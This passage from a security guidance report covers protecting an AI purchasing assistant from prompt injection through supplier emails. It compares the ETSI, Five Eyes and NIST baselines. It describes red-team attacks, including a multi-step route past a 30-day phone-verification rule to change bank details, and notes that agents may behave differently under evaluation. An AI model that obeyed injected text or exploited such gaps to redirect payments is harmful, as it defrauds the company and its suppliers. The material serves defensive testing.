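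The agencies also recommend considering simpler alternatives to an agent. The manufacturer could ask suppliers to submit invoices through a web form with separate fields for the order number and the amount. Ordinary software could then check both against the order, without a model having to read the invoice. The assistant would still be useful for suppliers who refuse to use the form.

At the acquisition stage, the controls a company needs depend on how it gets its model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* distinguishes between models a company hosts itself, models it uses through a cloud platform, and models it uses directly from a provider or inside a finished product. A manufacturer that hosts its own model has to patch the serving software. One that rents a model can't, so it needs a contract that specifies who will patch the software and how much notice the manufacturer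 gets before the model changes.

The manufacturer keeps some duties even though it rents the model. ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer, and anyone who deploys or maintains one as a system operator. The manufacturer is probably both, since it wrote the scaffolding and runs the assistant. ETSI also gives duties to data custodians, who control data access and integrity. Here that includes whoever runs the supplier database, who may not know about the AI project.

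The head of security, rather than the lead developer, approves the release, because the developer has a deadline and an incentive to consider the assistant finished. ETSI recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system. In a small company, the tester could be a programmer from another project.

Launching in stages limits the damage from early mistakes, but a successful pilot is weak evidence of security. Suppose the assistant processes 300 invoices in a pilot without making a false payment. If those invoices were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and the pilot may not have included any attacks. The pilot mainly shows that the assistant can handle ordinary invoices. The company should base any wider permissions on the red-team test as well as the pilot.

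The table does not include a second agent to approve the assistant's actions, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. Two copies of the same model reading the same email would probably make the same mistake. If an email deceives each copy 2% of the time, both could approve the attack in close to 2% of cases, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent. A fixed check on the account number does not have this weakness.

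Retirement is easy to neglect because the assistant no longer does anything, but its service account may still hold five permissions and its notes may still contain an attacker's claims. ETSI warns that security issues can transfer from one AI system to another. If the manufacturer copies the old notes into a new assistant, a false note about the packaging supplier's account is copied too. The manufacturer should delete the notes it doesn't need, keep any that an open investigation requires, and check the rest before reusing them.

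### Changes that call for new tests

ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling and risk management when they add or update a setting. They must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. ETSI recommends a new round of security tests for "major" updates to an AI system but does not define "major", so each company has to decide which changes count.

For the purchasing assistant, the decision could look like this:

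| Change | Why the old test result may no longer hold | Minimum new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a new version from the provider | Its resistance to injection and its choice of tool calls may both differ | Full red-team test |
| System prompt | New wording may affect how the model treats outside text | Stored set of past attacks; a full test if the instructions on outside text or tools changed |
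| Tool, including its code or description | The description enters the context, and the tool may be harmful in combination with others | Review of the description, then attacks that combine the tool with existing ones |
| Data source | Different people can now put text in the context | Injections planted in that source |
| Permission | The same attack can do more damage | New estimate of the worst result, and a test of the checks outside the model |

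Connecting the assistant to a shared drive requires a new test, because everyone who can save a file there can now write to its context. New content in an existing source doesn't require one. For example, anyone could already email the purchasing department, so the first message from a new supplier doesn't change who can write to the context.

Changing the assistant's permissions can greatly increase the risk without affecting the model's test results. Suppose finance employees catch half of all false payments before releasing them. If the company lets the assistant release payments itself, the expected loss from false payments doubles, even though the model is no easier to deceive. Such a change should go back to the head of purchasing, even if the technical work takes only a minute.

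Permissions can also become more dangerous even when nobody changes them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owner reviews its broad permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, modifies contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate. The manufacturer should therefore treat adding an agent that relies on the purchasing assistant as a change to the assistant too.

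In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using permission decisions that its software stored at start-up. Tests after a permission change should include an attempt to use the old permission, to check that its withdrawal took effect immediately.

The hardest change to notice is one the provider makes to a rented model without warning. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned interfaces, and a company should use a fixed version where it can. Otherwise, it can run a small set of known attacks against a copy of the assistant every night. For example, 50 attacks might normally succeed 2% of the time, and a new model version might raise this to 10%. If the attempts are independent, an alarm set at four or more successes would catch the change on the first night about 75% of the time and give a false alarm about once every eight weeks.

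Several small prompt edits can add up to a large change without any of them triggering a full test, so the company also needs to run full tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months.

### What a red-team test should measure

In a red-team test, people or software attack a system as a real attacker might, to find its failures. Many published tests report only how often the model followed injected instructions, but the manufacturer also needs to know whether the attack achieved anything.

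Suppose testers send 400 malicious emails to a full copy of the purchasing assistant. The model attempts a forbidden change of bank account in 40 sessions, and the company's check blocks all but one. The attack success rate is 10% if the testers count attempts and 0.25% if they count completed changes. The company needs both figures to assess the model on its own and the system as a whole.

The testers' one success deserves the most attention. Perhaps they first asked the assistant to update the supplier's telephone number, moved the copy's clock forward by 31 days, and then sent the new bank details. The 30-day waiting period for new telephone numbers would have passed, so the finance employee would have called the attacker. To fix this flaw, the company has to require confirmation for changes of telephone number too, because improving the model's average resistance would not fix it.

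A useful report would record, for each attack:

- how many attempts it took and how the testers changed the wording;
- which tool calls the model attempted, and which ones the software allowed;
- what changed in the supplier database, the finance system or the outgoing mail;
- whether anyone received an alert, and how long it took to stop the assistant;
- whether the assistant still completed the employee's request.

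The testers should also run ordinary invoices, including genuine changes of bank account. An assistant that blocked everything would have a perfect security score.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing agents at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, models and access, and both with and without other agents present. They also recommend sampling several responses to the same prompt to reveal the full range of an agent's behaviour, and the worst response is usually the most important one for a security test.

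Current methods for testing AI agents have limits. Small changes in wording can affect the results, which also vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. Testers can reduce these problems by writing each attack in several ways and using realistic invoices, but a good result still applies mainly to the attacks they tried.

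A quicker test leaves out the model. The tester takes the model's place and submits tool calls directly to the scaffolding, including the most harmful ones the assistant's permissions allow. This follows David C's advice to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker the model's tools. The test shows what would happen if the model were deceived, but not how easy it is to deceive. Its results don't vary with randomness in the model's output. With five tools, one person could probably cover the main cases in a day or two.

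### The technical baselines compared

EN 304 223 is the most settled of the four main baselines. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It applies to AI models and systems, including generative AI, but not to research systems that nobody will deploy. Many of its provisions are mandatory for any company that claims to follow it, and ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformance.

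Following the standard may not help with the EU AI Act. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no linked directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

The standard also leaves companies to work out much of how to secure agents. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but its examples of attacks for threat modelling are data poisoning and two methods of learning about training data. The standard requires companies to limit an AI system's permissions to those its function needs. The purchasing assistant needs all five of its permissions, so it would satisfy that provision but could still pay a thief. A provision on human oversight is more helpful. If a company relies on oversight to control a risk, it must build, verify and maintain technical measures for that oversight.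 The manufacturer's original telephone rule, which no software enforced, would fail this requirement.

The Five Eyes guidance is more specific about agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) followed in July with slightly different wording. The guidance is advisory, so a company can't be certified against it. It makes far more recommendations than most companies could carry out, from short-lived credentials to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, and it doesn't rank them.

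NIST's Cyber AI Profile adds AI considerations to the Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST assumes that its readers already have a cybersecurity programme. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft that year. In mid-November, the project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The control overlays should eventually be more detailed. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and setting values that the catalogue leaves open. An agent overlay could, for example, extend a general logging control to require that the log show where each tool argument came from. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. By early December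 2026 NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but its project page listed no draft for agents.

| Baseline | Scope | Status | Use for the purchasing assistant now |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Adopted European standard | Checklist of duties and who has them |
| Five Eyes guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners) | Agents built on language models | Published advice | Source of controls and test conditions |
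| Cyber AI Profile (NIST) | AI systems, AI for defence and attackers who use AI | Preliminary draft | Link to an existing Cybersecurity Framework programme |
| Control overlays (NIST) | Five proposed uses, two of them for agents | In development | None specific to agents yet |

A company starting today could use EN 304 223 to assign duties and the Five Eyes guidance to choose controls for its agents. It shouldn't wait for NIST's overlays, but if it already uses SP 800-53, it should record which of its controls each new measure extends, to make the overlays easier to adopt later.

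### Whether agents need a separate discipline

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, not as a "separate or standalone discipline". They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats. ETSI also treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that building on SP 800-53 is practical because many organisations already know how to plan and assess its controls.

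In June, Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of OWASP's 2026 report on agent security, argued that agents need a different kind of runtime control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). He was presenting the report's maturity model, which compares the kind of agent a company runs with how well the company governs it. If governance is inadequate, the company should either add agent-specific controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy. Fogel argued that agents operate at machine speed and scale, so monitoring must keep pace, with live baselines of normal behaviour and real-time containment. His employer, Pillar Security, has a commercial interest in this view.

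The two sides recommend many of the same controls. The Five Eyes agencies also want monitoring that can pause an agent and a central policy decision on each request. They accept that governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents. Fogel's argument supports different controls, but not a separate department to run them.

Most of the purchasing assistant's programme fits into existing processes. A supplier review can cover tool servers, and an incident plan can include a step for quarantining notes. Change management needs more adjustment because it relies on people to file a request before they change something, and the owner of an outside tool server may not file one. Comparing hashes solves this by detecting a changed tool description, which somebody then has to approve. Penetration testers have to get used to results that vary between runs.

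The existing programme has no obvious place for checking the source of each argument before a sensitive call, but the manufacturer can implement the most important part of that check as a business rule in the supplier database.

Fogel's point about speed matters more for alerts than for blocks. The assistant handles 300 invoices a day with four tool calls each, which makes 1,200 calls, or one every 24 seconds in an eight-hour day. A check that each call must pass would keep up at that rate or a much higher one. But an analyst who reads an alert after 20 minutes is too late to stop the change of bank account, though probably in time to stop the payment if finance hasn't released it. Companies should therefore use blocks for actions they can't reverse, such as emailing one supplier's prices to another, and can rely more on alerts for the rest.

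The case for a specialist team gets stronger as a company adds agents. If a hundred agents from different departments each had their own rules and log format, nobody could supervise them properly, and a small team running one policy engine would help. That team can still belong to the security department. Separating the two completely would make attacks like the bank-details fraud harder to investigate, because no single system or department holds all the evidence.

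The agencies therefore have the better argument about organisation, but Fogel is right that some controls have to be new. Neither side offers data on which arrangement prevents more losses.

### An order of priority for limited means

The UK's NCSC, as summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, advises organisations to decide in advance who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An agent that an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain is not ready for deployment. A small company can assign these roles in one meeting, and one person may hold several of them.

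After that, a company with little money or staff could work in this order:

1. Remove the most dangerous permissions. If purchasing staff made all 400 bank account changes a year by hand, at ten minutes each, it would take about 67 hours. The expected fraud loss in the earlier example was €36,800 a year.
2. Put a fixed check on each remaining action that could cause a serious loss, preferably in the system where the action takes effect.
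3. Make sure someone can switch off the assistant's tools, and practise doing it.
4. Log each tool call with the user's request and the sources in the context. The company can't recover this information after an attack if it never recorded it.
5. Fix the versions of models and packages where possible, and review changed tool descriptions before the assistant uses them.
6. Test the checks by submitting harmful tool calls directly, then test the whole assistant with malicious emails. Repeat the relevant part after each change that triggers a test.
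7. Add a filter if it doesn't block too much ordinary mail.

Choosing a model that resists injection well doesn't need to be a separate step in this order, because the company has to choose a model anyway and a more resistant one may cost little more. The company should not skip the first two steps because it has chosen such a model.

Learned anomaly detectors, a complete AI bill of materials and certification can usually wait. They take ongoing work, and none of them would stop the assistant from changing a supplier's account. If a customer or regulator requires one sooner, the company can reuse much of the evidence it has already collected.

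The order would change for a company whose assistant only answers questions from internal documents. The assistant has no dangerous actions to remove, so the company should start by checking who can add documents and who can read the answers.
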